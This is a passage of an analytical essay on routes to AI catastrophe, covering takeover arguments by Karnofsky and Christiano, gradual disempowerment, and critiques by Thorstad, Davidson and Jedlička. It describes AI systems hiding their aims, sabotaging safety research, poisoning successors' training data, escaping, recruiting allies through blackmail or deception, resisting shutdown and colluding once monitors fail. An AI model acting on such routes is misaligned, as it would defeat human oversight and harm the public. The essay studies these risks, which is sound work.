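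Sabien writes that people are arguably already as dependent on AI as Americans were on electricity in 1931. This looks like an exaggeration, because Hoover could list services whose interruption, even for an instant, would kill people, and Sabien gives no comparable list for AI.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that the military could still revoke any one model's authority, since it quickly found another supplier. Supplying models for a classified network is also very different from letting them command troops, and the public record of the dispute does not show that any model had that role.

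AI probably has its most consequential authority inside the companies that build it, where agents help develop and test later models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed eight pathways by which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. Only two involve escape, either by the model copying itself outside the company or by it running inside the company without authorisation. Most of the others involve a model misusing its work, for example by holding back effort on safety research, hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the data used to train its successors. The list does not show which pathways are most likely, and some might help a later model escape.

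Some safety researchers expect to give AI much more authority over AI development. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that refusing to defer to AI will become increasingly uncompetitive. It considers a future in which AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, manage other dangers and make the strategic decisions. If those systems turned out to be seriously misaligned, people would no longer have control. The post describes a hurried handover as hugely risky and argues that having more time would be much better, but concludes that handing over may still be the best available option if there is no time to spare. A misaligned AI with this authority could pass its aims on to its successors without leaving its developer's computers.

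## Whether AI has to overpower humanity

A misaligned AI might not have to defeat humanity, the last step in the takeover story, if people had already put it in charge of developing its successors or running an army.

An AI able to overpower all its opponents at once would have what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. He defined this as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition but adopts a more specific one, which requires an effective countermeasure to every move an opponent could make. An AI with that advantage might never use it, because its opponents could see that resisting was hopeless. The advantage also depends on the opponents. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology able to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not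 be enough today. The term now comes up in debates about countries too, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) applies it to a lead in AI that its holder could keep indefinitely.

### Defeat and loss of power

Discussions of takeover often run four claims together:

- One AI rules the world.
- Many AI systems jointly displace people.
- AI defeats human resistance.
- People end up permanently without power.

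Permanent disempowerment means that people lose control and never regain it. Military defeat by AI and rule by a single AI are ways it might happen, but each of the three can occur without the others. A group of AIs could defeat every army and then divide the world among themselves, leaving no single ruler. One AI could come to rule without a fight because governments kept handing it decisions. People could also lose a war against AI and regain control ten years later.

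The philosopher Adam Bales adds in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI gaining power is different from humans losing it. Arguments that AI will seek power mostly concern the power to get things done, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes richer, and everyone else becomes healthier. Power over other people does not work this way, because someone who holds it without legitimate authority takes something from them. So even if AI will gain power, showing that humans will lose it requires a further argument.

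Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. AI could dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them, deprive them of the ability to build a good life, or disenfranchise humanity by leaving it no influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Permanent disempowerment is disenfranchisement that lasts for ever. Bales thinks an AI would have little reason to cause it unless its goals covered long periods and large scales. For example, a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, might have a reason to control civilisation, but one whose only goal is to give good advice on one share purchase in the next minute would not.

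### Whether AI could win

It is natural to assume that AI could defeat humanity only if it were vastly more intelligent than people. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post, Holden Karnofsky argued that numbers could be enough. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a company that has just trained one already owns the hardware to run a great many copies:

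copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year

Karnofsky assumed that AI able to do roughly any intellectual work a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036. Using a published forecast of the system's training and running costs, he estimated that several hundred million copies could run. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same machines.

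People could still unplug those machines. Karnofsky expected the AIs to prevent this by setting up a "headquarters", a property where their servers and factories would be safe from shutdown. A human ally might rent it, so that on paper it belonged to a person. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and supporters, governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries today.

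The argument is about what would happen if AIs tried to overpower humanity, and it assumes that nearly all of them would try together. Karnofsky acknowledges this, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate against them. On that assumption, it doesn't help that many companies and governments have their own AI, but it would help a lot if the assumption were false, because people would then have millions of loyal AI copies on their side.

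*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether leading in AI would give a country a decisive advantage over its rivals. If progress is continuous, those rivals will probably have AI only slightly worse than the leader's, so the lead may not be decisive even if the leader's AI could defeat an opponent who had only today's. Countries that feared falling behind might also turn to sabotage or missile strikes before the leader's advantage became decisive. In the case of a misaligned AI, the presence of other AIs almost as capable would protect humanity only if some of them were on humanity's side, which they would not be if they all had the same flaw.

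Bales doubts that force would be the best way for an AI to obtain human labour or remove a human threat. Countries often trade for what they could try to take, because war harms even the winner. An AI that attacked people would also risk retaliation from people using other AIs. His case for disempowerment through control over people depends on AI being in a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to control people but weak enough to want their work or fear their interference. Whether such a zone exists is an open question. A much stronger AI would have less reason to control people, but also less reason to avoid harming them.

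### Whether AI would try

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether AI would want to disempower humanity. He accepts that power helps with many goals, but argues that this does not show that many agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI can also be misaligned without endangering anyone, for example if it slightly overvalues people drinking green tea.

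He also criticises a mathematical argument that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either be switched off or enter a room with two states, and it settles in whichever state it values most. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two room states. Shutdown ranks highest in two of them, so the agent avoids it in the other four. In general, most assignments of value favour whichever side offers more options.

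Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has four states and the room still has two, the agent's favourite state is in Dreamland in two thirds of the possible assignments. By the same reasoning, most AIs would go to Dreamland and stay there. If that conclusion seems absurd, it is probably because training does not assign values at random, in which case we can learn little about shutdown by counting possible assignments either.

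This is a good objection to the claim that almost any capable AI would seek total power. It is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which requires only that some deployed systems seek power on a large scale. Thorstad's evidence from language models is also thin. He asked GPT-4o, now an old model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. But a model can identify what is wrong and still behave badly, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed.

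If Thorstad is right, deliberate conquest is less likely, but an AI could still contribute to a catastrophe with aims far more limited than taking over the world. Sotala suggests that an AI that turns on its creators might only want to act more freely and protect itself from stronger AIs.

### Gaining power by being useful

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes AI systems that seek influence and at first gain it peacefully, mostly by being useful and looking harmless. They meet no resistance because they provide good services, such as making money for their owners or giving reasonable policy advice so that more people will consult them.

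Influence gained this way can keep growing. In a 2016 post, Sotala counts it as one of four ways AI could gain a decisive advantage over people. As AI systems make up more of the economy, people have more reason to develop them and to hand control to them. An AI that had become powerful gradually might also find a way to become far more powerful suddenly. By the time anyone wanted to resist, it might be too late to succeed. The likely result is permanent disempowerment, with people still alive and perhaps rich. Extinction would require a further step, such as the AI later deciding that people were in its way.

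Some people may protect a misaligned AI from those who want to stop it. Karnofsky lists several ways for AIs to recruit allies, including blackmail, deception and sincere promises of good treatment once AI is in charge. Christiano expects many people would simply sympathise with AI systems. A government might also shelter an AI in return for military help, and its enemies would then find it hard to give up their own AIs.

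The blog Astral Codex Ten compares this to the European colonisation of the Americas. A native leader losing a civil war might offer the British a foothold in return for soldiers, and the other side would then have to make a deal with the French. People could see where this was leading but could not coordinate to stop it. The comparison is better support for the claim that divided groups struggle to resist a takeover than for the claim that a takeover could be peaceful, since Europeans also used a great deal of force.

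The outcome of this route depends on whether the allies stay in control of the AI. If they do, a few people have seized power with its help, which is a different catastrophe from AI taking control. If they lose control too, everyone is disempowered, including the allies.

### An uneasy sharing of power

AIs and people might also end up sharing power without either side winning outright. In one scenario from Astral Codex Ten, AIs with different aims control most of the economy but find it useful to keep markets, courts and some form of government. People are in a position like that of Native Americans in the United States today, poor and with little political power but protected by the same laws as everyone else.

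The post gives three reasons why a stronger group might leave a weaker one alone. The stronger group may have moral scruples, which misaligned AIs may or may not share. The weaker group may be able to do enough damage that an attack isn't worth it, but this protection would fade as AI's lead grew. Other groups may fear that they will be next, which would help people only if some AIs saw themselves in a similar position. If every copy of a company's model had the same values, a handful of large AI factions might make treaties with one another and leave people out. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*, gave an arrangement of this kind only about a 5% chance of working.

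There would be no existential catastrophe if people kept a real and lasting share of influence. But losing all influence would permanently disempower them, even if they kept legal protection and no AI broke the law.

Sharing power also makes bargains possible. People could reward a misaligned AI for admitting its aims, and then use what it told them to correct other copies. An AI that expected to take over the world would refuse, but one that expected to spend its existence under close supervision might accept. It would have to trust people to keep the bargain, because current law would not force them to.

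### Destruction without a ruler

An AI can cause a catastrophe without taking over. Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, a lower bar than world domination. One of his examples is an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people. Such an AI might misjudge its chances or destroy the power stations and data centres it needs, and nobody would be in control afterwards.

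Such an attack would have to be extraordinarily destructive to count as an existential catastrophe. The deaths of 500 million people would be the worst disaster in history, but about 94% of humanity would survive. The attack would more plausibly cause an irreversible collapse, in which the survivors can never rebuild, than extinction. RAND's study found that scattered survivors are very hard to eliminate, and an AI that had destroyed itself could not search for them.

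### When many systems fail together

The second part of *What failure looks like* describes a world that depends on AI systems, many of which fail at once. A system that seeks influence will score well in training, because doing its job well is a good way to get influence. People might give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, but this rewards influence-seeking systems for seeming trustworthy.

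Some systems fail early. An automated company might run off with its investors' money, or a law enforcement system might defend itself when officials try to retire it. People fix these problems one at a time. If they are good at it, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would alarm them into larger changes. Meanwhile they automate more, until society could no longer recover from many systems failing together.

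Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave and make the disruption worse. The added disruption puts other systems in conditions unlike those they were trained for, and some of them misbehave too. Frightened people also make mistakes.

In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) explained why so many failures might coincide. In a world with many AIs, one misbehaving AI is usually not a serious threat because the others would report or stop it. But if developers train their best systems in similar ways, many may share a willingness to take over when they can. Each system's chance of success depends on what the others do, as in a revolt or a coup. Rebelling is pointless until the systems expect one another to rebel, at which point obeying is no longer the safer choice.

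Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gains 1 if it joins a successful takeover and loses 4 if the takeover fails and its developer retrains it. Joining is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. In normal times the chance is close to zero, so every system behaves well. Then a war distracts the people and systems that would intervene, a few AIs stop obeying, and the chance rises to 85%. All the others now have a reason to join, although their aims haven't changed. They don't need to agree on a plan, because they are all reacting to the same events.

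The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer AI systems have to rebel to start one. Correcting small failures may not help. Christiano worries that systems trained not to misbehave in small ways could learn that misbehaviour succeeds only when it is too big for people to correct.

The Hugging Face attack offers limited support for this scenario. It shows that systems built on similar models can join in one another's misconduct, but most of the agents were only trying to pass a test, and a few refused to take part. Christiano considered outcomes like the one he described plausible but not very likely, with a probability in the tens of percent. He also thought in 2023 that people would probably be fine if every deep-learning system that existed then turned against them.

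His scenario does not need a single AI that plans a conquest and then rules. In the violent version, the systems still collectively overpower the people trying to regain control. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. When the leaders try to respond through other automated institutions, those ignore them too. Both versions usually involve some concealment, since the systems look harmless until they stand to gain from rebelling.

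### What makes the loss permanent

Power that an AI never seized can, in principle, be taken back. Shareholders can dismiss a manager, and a parliament can repeal the law that put an AI in charge of an agency. Conquest prevents this by killing the people who would take power back or by depriving them of the means. On a route without conquest, something else has to prevent it:

| What takes the place of conquest | Why people do not take power back | Possible endpoint |
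|---|---|---|
| An advantage the AI never has to use | Everyone can see that resistance would fail | Permanent disempowerment, or extinction later |
| Control of police, armies and monitoring | The institutions that would enforce the decision do not obey | Permanent disempowerment, or extinction later |
| Dependence on AI for essential services | Switching it off would cost too many lives | Permanent disempowerment, if the dependence lasts |
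| Human supporters | Those who want to act cannot win over or defeat the rest | Permanent disempowerment, if the supporters also lose control |
| Destruction | There are no survivors, or they cannot rebuild | Extinction or irreversible collapse |

Christiano's scenario relies mainly on control of institutions. In his talk, he imagines AI systems doing most of the monitoring of other AI systems, because events move too fast and are too complicated for people. If the monitors fail along with everything else, people have no reliable way to find and remove the faulty systems. The AIs left running after the crisis are also sophisticated enough to resist removal.

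Dependence and human support are weaker because engineers can build alternatives and supporters can change their minds. Even a small yearly chance of recovery adds up over time. If people have a 2% chance each year of regaining control, they have an 87% chance of doing so within a century. The loss is likely to be permanent only if the yearly chance shrinks over time. If the 2% halves every ten years, the chance that people ever regain control is only about a third.

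On a peaceful route, people's position therefore has to keep weakening after they have lost control. Their skills might decay, or the AI might use the time to gain the kind of decisive advantage that Sotala describes. In the second case, the AI could defeat humanity even if it never has to. An AI does not strictly have to overpower humanity to disempower it permanently, but on many peaceful routes the loss may be permanent only because people would lose if they fought.

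In the four-step example, which used invented numbers, a misaligned AI had a 10% chance of concealing its aims and escaping. If it did, it had a 30% chance of overpowering humanity, so the risk of catastrophe was 3%. An AI that escaped but didn't overpower humanity could still gain permanent power peacefully, or wreck civilisation in a failed attempt. If that happened in 10% of the remaining cases, it would add 0.7 percentage points to the risk, and about 81% of catastrophes would still involve overpowering humanity. If it happened in 25% of them, it would add 1.75 points, and the share would fall to about 63%. These additions count only permanent losses, so they would be half as large if people recovered in half of those cases.

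## Catastrophe through the gradual handover of human roles

Christiano's influence-seeking systems gain power peacefully, but people might lose control of their future even if no AI seeks power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could replace people in one role after another until humanity had no real influence left, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated betrayal.

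### The argument from usefulness

Kulveit gives a short version in a later post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. To the extent that civilisation serves people, it does so mostly because people are extremely useful to the economy, to states and to the spread of culture. When human thinking stops being useful, we should expect these systems to serve people less well. The longer argument has six steps:

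1. Institutions need people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. People can withhold all of these things, so institutions have to treat them tolerably.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in almost every role, including decision-making and even companionship.
3. Organisations that replace people outperform those that don't. Managers and officials who resist eventually lose their positions to others who do not.
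4. Institutions that no longer need people lose a reason to look after them.
5. Changes in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another, so people can't easily use one of them to repair the others.
6. People end up with too little influence to reverse the process.

The first step only partly explains why institutions serve people. Rich countries spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Affection and moral belief explain some of this spending, but pensioners also vote and have relatives who work, so governments still need their consent. The argument depends on how much protection people would keep if almost nobody's work mattered, and there is no clear historical case of that.

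The need for human labour has also limited which cultures survive. A culture that killed its members or made them unproductive used to die out or lose ground to its neighbours. If machines did all the work, such a culture could keep spreading. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts this part of the argument, though he criticises much of the rest.

The process could begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that unaided people will first compete with people who use AI assistants. If those with assistants perform better but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still do part of it.

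*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future. No single authority exercises that capacity, so people can lose it through many local decisions to delegate, even if each decision is sensible. For example, a town council that lets an AI draft its budget saves time and can still reject the draft. If every council does this for thirty years, few people will remember how to write a budget, and a council that rejects the AI's draft will have nothing to replace it with.

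### A state that no longer needs its workers

Take an invented country with a total income of $1,000 billion a year. Its government taxes wages at 30% and income from capital, such as profits and rent, at 20%. Over thirty years, AI triples the country's income but replaces most of its workers:

| | At the start (billions) | Thirty years later (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $600 | $150 |
| Income from capital | $400 | $2,850 |
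| Tax on wages | $180 | $45 |
| Tax on income from capital | $80 | $570 |
| Share of tax revenue from wages | 69% | 7% |

At the start, a general strike would directly threaten more than two thirds of the government's revenue and stop the factories, so the government has a practical reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. Thirty years later, a strike by everyone who still had a job would threaten 7% of revenue, and the machines would keep running. The government by then has more than twice as much money and could easily support everyone, but it would lose much less than before if it didn't.

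Politics and culture change at the same time. A few AI companies now pay most of the taxes, so ministers are reluctant to upset them. The companies spend part of their profits arguing against limits on automation. AI systems produce most of the news and entertainment. The police and the army rely on machines, so a government facing mass protests no longer has to worry that its soldiers will refuse to fire.

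Suppose the country still holds elections, and voters demand a higher tax on AI. Officials ask their AI systems to assess the plan. The systems correctly predict that the companies would move abroad, so the government drops the plan. Voters can't use the state to protect their incomes because the state depends on the companies, and they can no longer hurt the companies through strikes or boycotts.

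The closest real comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from natural resources. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on tokens (the small units of text that AI models process), argues that such states have little incentive to look after their people. It overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent much of their oil income on their citizens while giving them little political power, so these countries are a better warning about disempowerment than about poverty.

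Norway is a more hopeful example. It was an established democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, which shows that people can keep a vote that counts even when the state has another source of money. But Norway still needs its workers, so it is not evidence of how a democracy would fare if it did not need them.

*Position* recommends introducing the token tax before governments lose their incentive to help. The tax could pay for generous benefits but would also make the government more dependent on AI revenue. To keep their influence, people would need lasting power over how the government spent the money.

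### Measurable goals and accumulating harms

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes the paper by Kulveit and colleagues as expanding a prediction by Christiano. The first part of his essay *What failure looks like* describes a slow decline that comes from optimising what people can measure. The second part, for which the essay is best known here, describes a faster failure in which many AI systems fail together.

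Machine learning is much better at improving things people can measure than things they can't. A police force can train an AI to reduce reported crime, but reports fall when victims give up on the police as well as when crime is prevented. A company can measure its profits far more easily than its benefit to society. Christiano expects people to correct the worst results by improving their measures. But as AI does more of society's work, people understand less of it, and their reasoning has to compete with systems that trial and error has made very persuasive. Official figures keep improving while people lose the ability to change society's direction.

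*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the main scenario in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 accumulative account of AI risk. Manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations slowly weaken society's institutions, then converge and set off a chain of failures that ends in irreversible collapse. For instance, a country might recover from a serious cyberattack while people trust its government and its hospitals have money in reserve, but not from the same attack after a decade of fraud and unemployment.

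The three accounts differ in what goes wrong:

| Account | Why people lose control | What the AI systems do | Likely endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's first part | People cannot steer AI towards goals they cannot measure | Pursue measurable substitutes for what people want | Permanent disempowerment |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | Possibly just what their operators want | Permanent disempowerment, perhaps followed by extinction |
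| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover | Cause or assist separate harms | Irreversible collapse |

Better measurement would help with Christiano's problem but might do nothing for Kulveit's, because a government could know exactly how badly its citizens were doing and still have no strong reason to act. Unlike the other two, Kasirzadeh's scenario requires a final crisis, and it could happen while people's work was still valuable.

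Chin groups accumulative and gradual loss of control together, though the pathway in the paper is closer to Kulveit's. In it, AI with general abilities displaces human labour, and people lose their autonomy. Chin classifies this as unintentional and points out that people may welcome the hazard itself, since capable AI has large benefits. Much of the prevention would then have to come later, through how society adopts AI and supports the people it displaces.

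### Whether the AI has to be misaligned

The systems in the first part of Christiano's essay are mildly misaligned, because they pursue a measure in place of the goal behind it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that even aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment. In the invented country, the companies' AI might make money exactly as its owners wished and the army's AI might obey every order, but people would still lose influence because the institutions using the AI no longer needed them. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* similarly treats the problem as major even in worlds that would have survived the more dramatic dangers.

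Davidson thinks the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or leave some people in power. If people stop earning wages, the income goes to the owners of the machines, who by default are people. AI could invest their money for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people. On this view, the economic argument is a reason to expect extreme inequality, but not a reason to expect everyone to lose power.

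In a comment on Davidson's post, Kulveit wrote that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. Another commenter added that people who live on savings are more vulnerable than workers, because a worker who loses everything can earn money again. Kulveit also doubted that formal power would continue to give people real power. For example, Britain still collects taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has very little say in how the government spends them.

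A reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were both executed after trying to defy their parliaments, and later British kings had good reason to compromise. The example of kings shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but it is poor evidence that the people who run governments and AI companies would give up their power without noticing.

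Those people are Davidson's main reason for doubt. A few countries and companies lead in AI, so perhaps only dozens of people would have to cooperate to protect their own positions. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. This is a rough judgement he reached after a couple of days with the paper, but it raises a good question, because Kulveit and colleagues explain more clearly how most people would lose influence than how the last powerful people would.

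If a small group stays in charge, most of humanity may still have permanently lost its influence, but to other people rather than to AI.

Davidson finds a distinct danger in AI that is mildly misaligned but does not seek power. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies competing to sell systems that give their users a small benefit but put more than 99% of resources towards worthless aims. Anyone who refuses to use these systems falls behind. People come to prefer AI that flatters them and adopt ideologies that excuse what is happening.

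He considers this story coherent but doubts that the mild misalignment would last, because developers could set millions of AIs to work on removing it. If those AIs were trustworthy enough, they would make progress. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that hides its aims. The story therefore works only if alignment stays difficult for a long time even without sabotage.

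### Whether aligned AI would warn people

If developers had solved alignment, leaders could ask an AI what would happen if they continued to hand over decisions. An honest and capable AI would tell them that they were about to lose power, which would give even selfish leaders a reason to listen. It could also help them reach an agreement with their rivals.

Kulveit replies that he expects a government's AI adviser to be loyal to the government as an institution rather than to the people nominally in charge of it. It might protect the state's revenue and stability while ministers approved whatever it recommended. An AI that obeyed the president personally would avoid this problem, but it would also turn a republic into a dictatorship, which he expects officials and citizens to fight. Davidson asks why the ministers would not see the danger and change the AI's instructions. Their ability to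 do so would depend on how much control they still had over those instructions.

An adviser can also be honest without being much help. Kulveit imagines one that confirms people are losing power and says the government needs radical reform, but declines to explain how to force the reform through because doing so would be illegal.

A co-author of the paper argues that leaders might understand the danger and continue anyway. A leader could accept a bargain that brought a hundred years of wealth and power before AI took over. Once some leaders accepted, others would find it hard to keep up without a similar bargain. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the benefits. Another commenter points out that political leaders already appoint bad advisers and listen to them.

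Much of this disagreement depends on how much a group loses by keeping people in charge. As an invented example, suppose two groups start with equal resources and only one insists on human control. If that group loses 10% of its resources once as a result, it will still have about 47% of the combined total. If its resources instead shrink by 5% a year relative to its rival's, its share will drop to about 7% after 50 years.

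Critics of the argument tend to think alignment takes a one-time effort, after which an AI can compete just as hard on its owners' behalf and leave them to decide how to use what it gains. Defenders expect a lasting competitive disadvantage, because people need time to check an AI's work and a rival that skips the checks can act sooner. Aligned AI would protect people much better if the critics are right.

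Governments might also neglect a warning because something else always seems more urgent. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a speculative future, around 2049, in which governments respond to visible emergencies while people's economic influence slowly erodes. Elections continue, and representatives approve what AI systems recommend. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but it illustrates why good advice alone would not be enough, because leaders would have to act before the loss of influence became an emergency.

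### Resistance and reversal

Jedlička's main criticism is that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. A scenario with only the first kind will always get worse. For example, automation might make companies richer, and they might use the money to lobby for more automation, but it might also make people angry enough to strike, protest and elect governments that restrict it.

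He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which rioters destroyed threshing machines. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and bargained collectively to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. He expects rival political groups to form, with people whose livelihoods depend on AI on one side and people who have lost work or independence on the other.

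The handover may also proceed differently in different countries. The European Union's labour protections could soften the effects of job losses, and China's government tightly controls how companies deploy AI. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues expect. People who believe predictions of disaster may also restrict AI before it becomes powerful enough to fulfil them. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development.

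Kulveit and colleagues do give reasons why resistance would fail. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and, as Jedlička acknowledges, they expect AI-equipped security forces to hold off a revolution. But they say little about the conflict itself, so the criticism of what their scenarios emphasise is fair.

The historical examples are also less reassuring than they look. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and industry kept mechanising. Workers later won better conditions partly through strikes, which worked because factories still needed their labour. In a gradual handover that need disappears, so resistance is more likely to succeed early, while people can still withhold labour that is needed.

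Davidson sees an advantage in the slow pace, because people will understand the danger much better once it is under way and could use powerful AI to respond. In the invented country, waiting would be reasonable in the first decade, when the government still depended on wages. By the third decade, people would understand the problem very well but have much less power to solve it.

Jedlička does not rule out disempowerment. A government might crush a revolt and become more secure than before, perhaps permanently, and he warns against assuming that societies will always correct themselves just because they often have. His argument suggests that a smooth, worldwide decline is less likely, but it leaves open who would win a conflict over AI.

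### The November 2026 votes on data centres

Local ballot measures in the United States on 3 November 2026 were a small test of whether the public will stay passive. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes a count of 41 measures in ten states on restricting the construction of data centres, which house the computers that AI runs on. Voters favoured restriction in all but one, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial bans. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for certain developments.

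These results count against any scenario in which people watch AI spread without resisting. Residents saw a drawback, organised against it and defeated a wealthy industry in nearly every contest. Jedlička says the gradual scenarios leave out this kind of opposing feedback, which appeared while AI companies were still expanding quickly.

The voters, however, were deciding about buildings, not about how much authority to give AI. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports concerns about energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility costs and pollution, and presents the votes as part of a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. Someone could vote against a data centre and still use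 AI at work. A data centre is also an easier target than a slow change in who makes a government's decisions, because it stands in a particular place and may raise people's bills.

The 41 contests overrepresent places where a project had already caused a dispute, since people are more likely to put a measure on the ballot there. They also show little about whether local resistance can change a national trend. A company that loses a site in Ohio can look for one in another state or abroad, and a town that turns it away may lose tax revenue to a town that accepts it. If that happens often, the votes will fit Kulveit's argument that those who resist fall behind. A stronger test would be whether the restrictions reduce the total computing power that companies build, or lead to laws that reserve certain decisions for people.

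### The steps this route requires

For gradual handover to end in permanent disempowerment, five things have to happen:

1. AI replaces people in most of the roles that give them influence, including roles in government and the armed forces.
2. Competition punishes organisations and countries that keep people in those roles.
3. People lose their leverage, so that they can no longer get their way by withholding work, taxes, votes or obedience, and owning property does not make up for it.
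4. People fail to coordinate on a response while they still could.
5. The loss becomes irreversible.

Capable AI makes the first two steps easier to believe than the last three. Mass unemployment would not be enough for the third step, because unemployed people could still vote and own shares. Aligned advisers and public resistance make the fourth less likely. On the fifth, Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could keep formal authority after permanently losing real influence, so continued elections would not prove that people were safe. Nor would heavy dependence on AI prove that they had lost control.

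This route leaves out every step of the usual takeover story. No AI has to have the wrong goals, hide anything, escape or defeat anyone. But the route has five demanding steps of its own, so it is no shorter. If each had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the probability of the whole route would be about 3%, the same as for the invented four-step takeover. If the first two steps were certain, the probability would rise to 12.5%. If public resistance then cut the chance of failed coordination from 50% to 10%, it would fall to 2.5%.

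People would also have to prevent the two kinds of catastrophe differently. One engineer who reads the right transcript might expose a hidden plot, whereas a gradual handover happens in the open and many people have to agree to stop it. But they have years to do so and may get many chances to correct a bad decision.

Only the versions of gradual handover that involve misaligned AI add directly to the risk of a misaligned-AI catastrophe, while the others add to the overall danger from AI. Gradual handover may matter more as a way of making a takeover easier than as a separate route to catastrophe. A country would be much easier for a misaligned AI to take over if its army were automated and no one there still knew how to run the power grid.

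## What every route to catastrophe still requires

Gradual handover can leave out every step of the usual takeover story, but other things have to happen in their place. That is also true of the other routes. The table compares four routes in their simplest forms:

| Step in the takeover story | Concealed takeover | Overt misalignment in use | Granted authority | Gradual handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
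| The AI has wrong goals | Required | Required | Required | Replaced by institutions that stop needing people |
| It hides them | Required | Replaced by people who keep using it anyway | Replaced by trust in an AI whose faults nobody has found | Absent |
| It escapes | Required | Required | Replaced by access that people give it | Replaced by roles that people hand over |
| It overpowers humanity | Required | Required | Replaced by dependence on the AI, or by its control of police and armies | Replaced by people's loss of leverage |

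Real cases could mix these routes. For example, a government might knowingly put a misaligned AI in charge of its army, and the AI would then not need to hide or escape. No step is required on all four routes, so none is necessary for an AI catastrophe in general. Wrong goals come closest to being necessary, and they are necessary by definition if we count only catastrophes that misaligned AI causes.

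Three broader conditions seem to hold on every route. AI systems have effective power on a vast scale, that power works against human interests, and no one corrects the problem before the loss is permanent. One convincing counterexample would show that a condition is not strictly necessary.

### Power on a vast scale

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) consider the idea that AI might become "extremely powerful", meaning capable enough to threaten humanity's survival, and describe four ways people could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming that powerful, or people could ban the research. If AI does become that powerful, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable any AI whose goals would lead it to do so. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so each failure is a necessary condition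 for catastrophe.

Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics objects that scientific barriers might not be enough to protect people. A financial crisis can start when a shock hits many connected banks that have let their reserves run down, even if no single bank is strong enough to manipulate the world economy. Many AI systems of modest ability could similarly leave society's institutions vulnerable to a shock, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative account. If Vredenburgh is right, no single AI has to be extremely powerful, but the systems' combined effect still has to be vast, so the requirement of extreme power holds for AI systems taken together.

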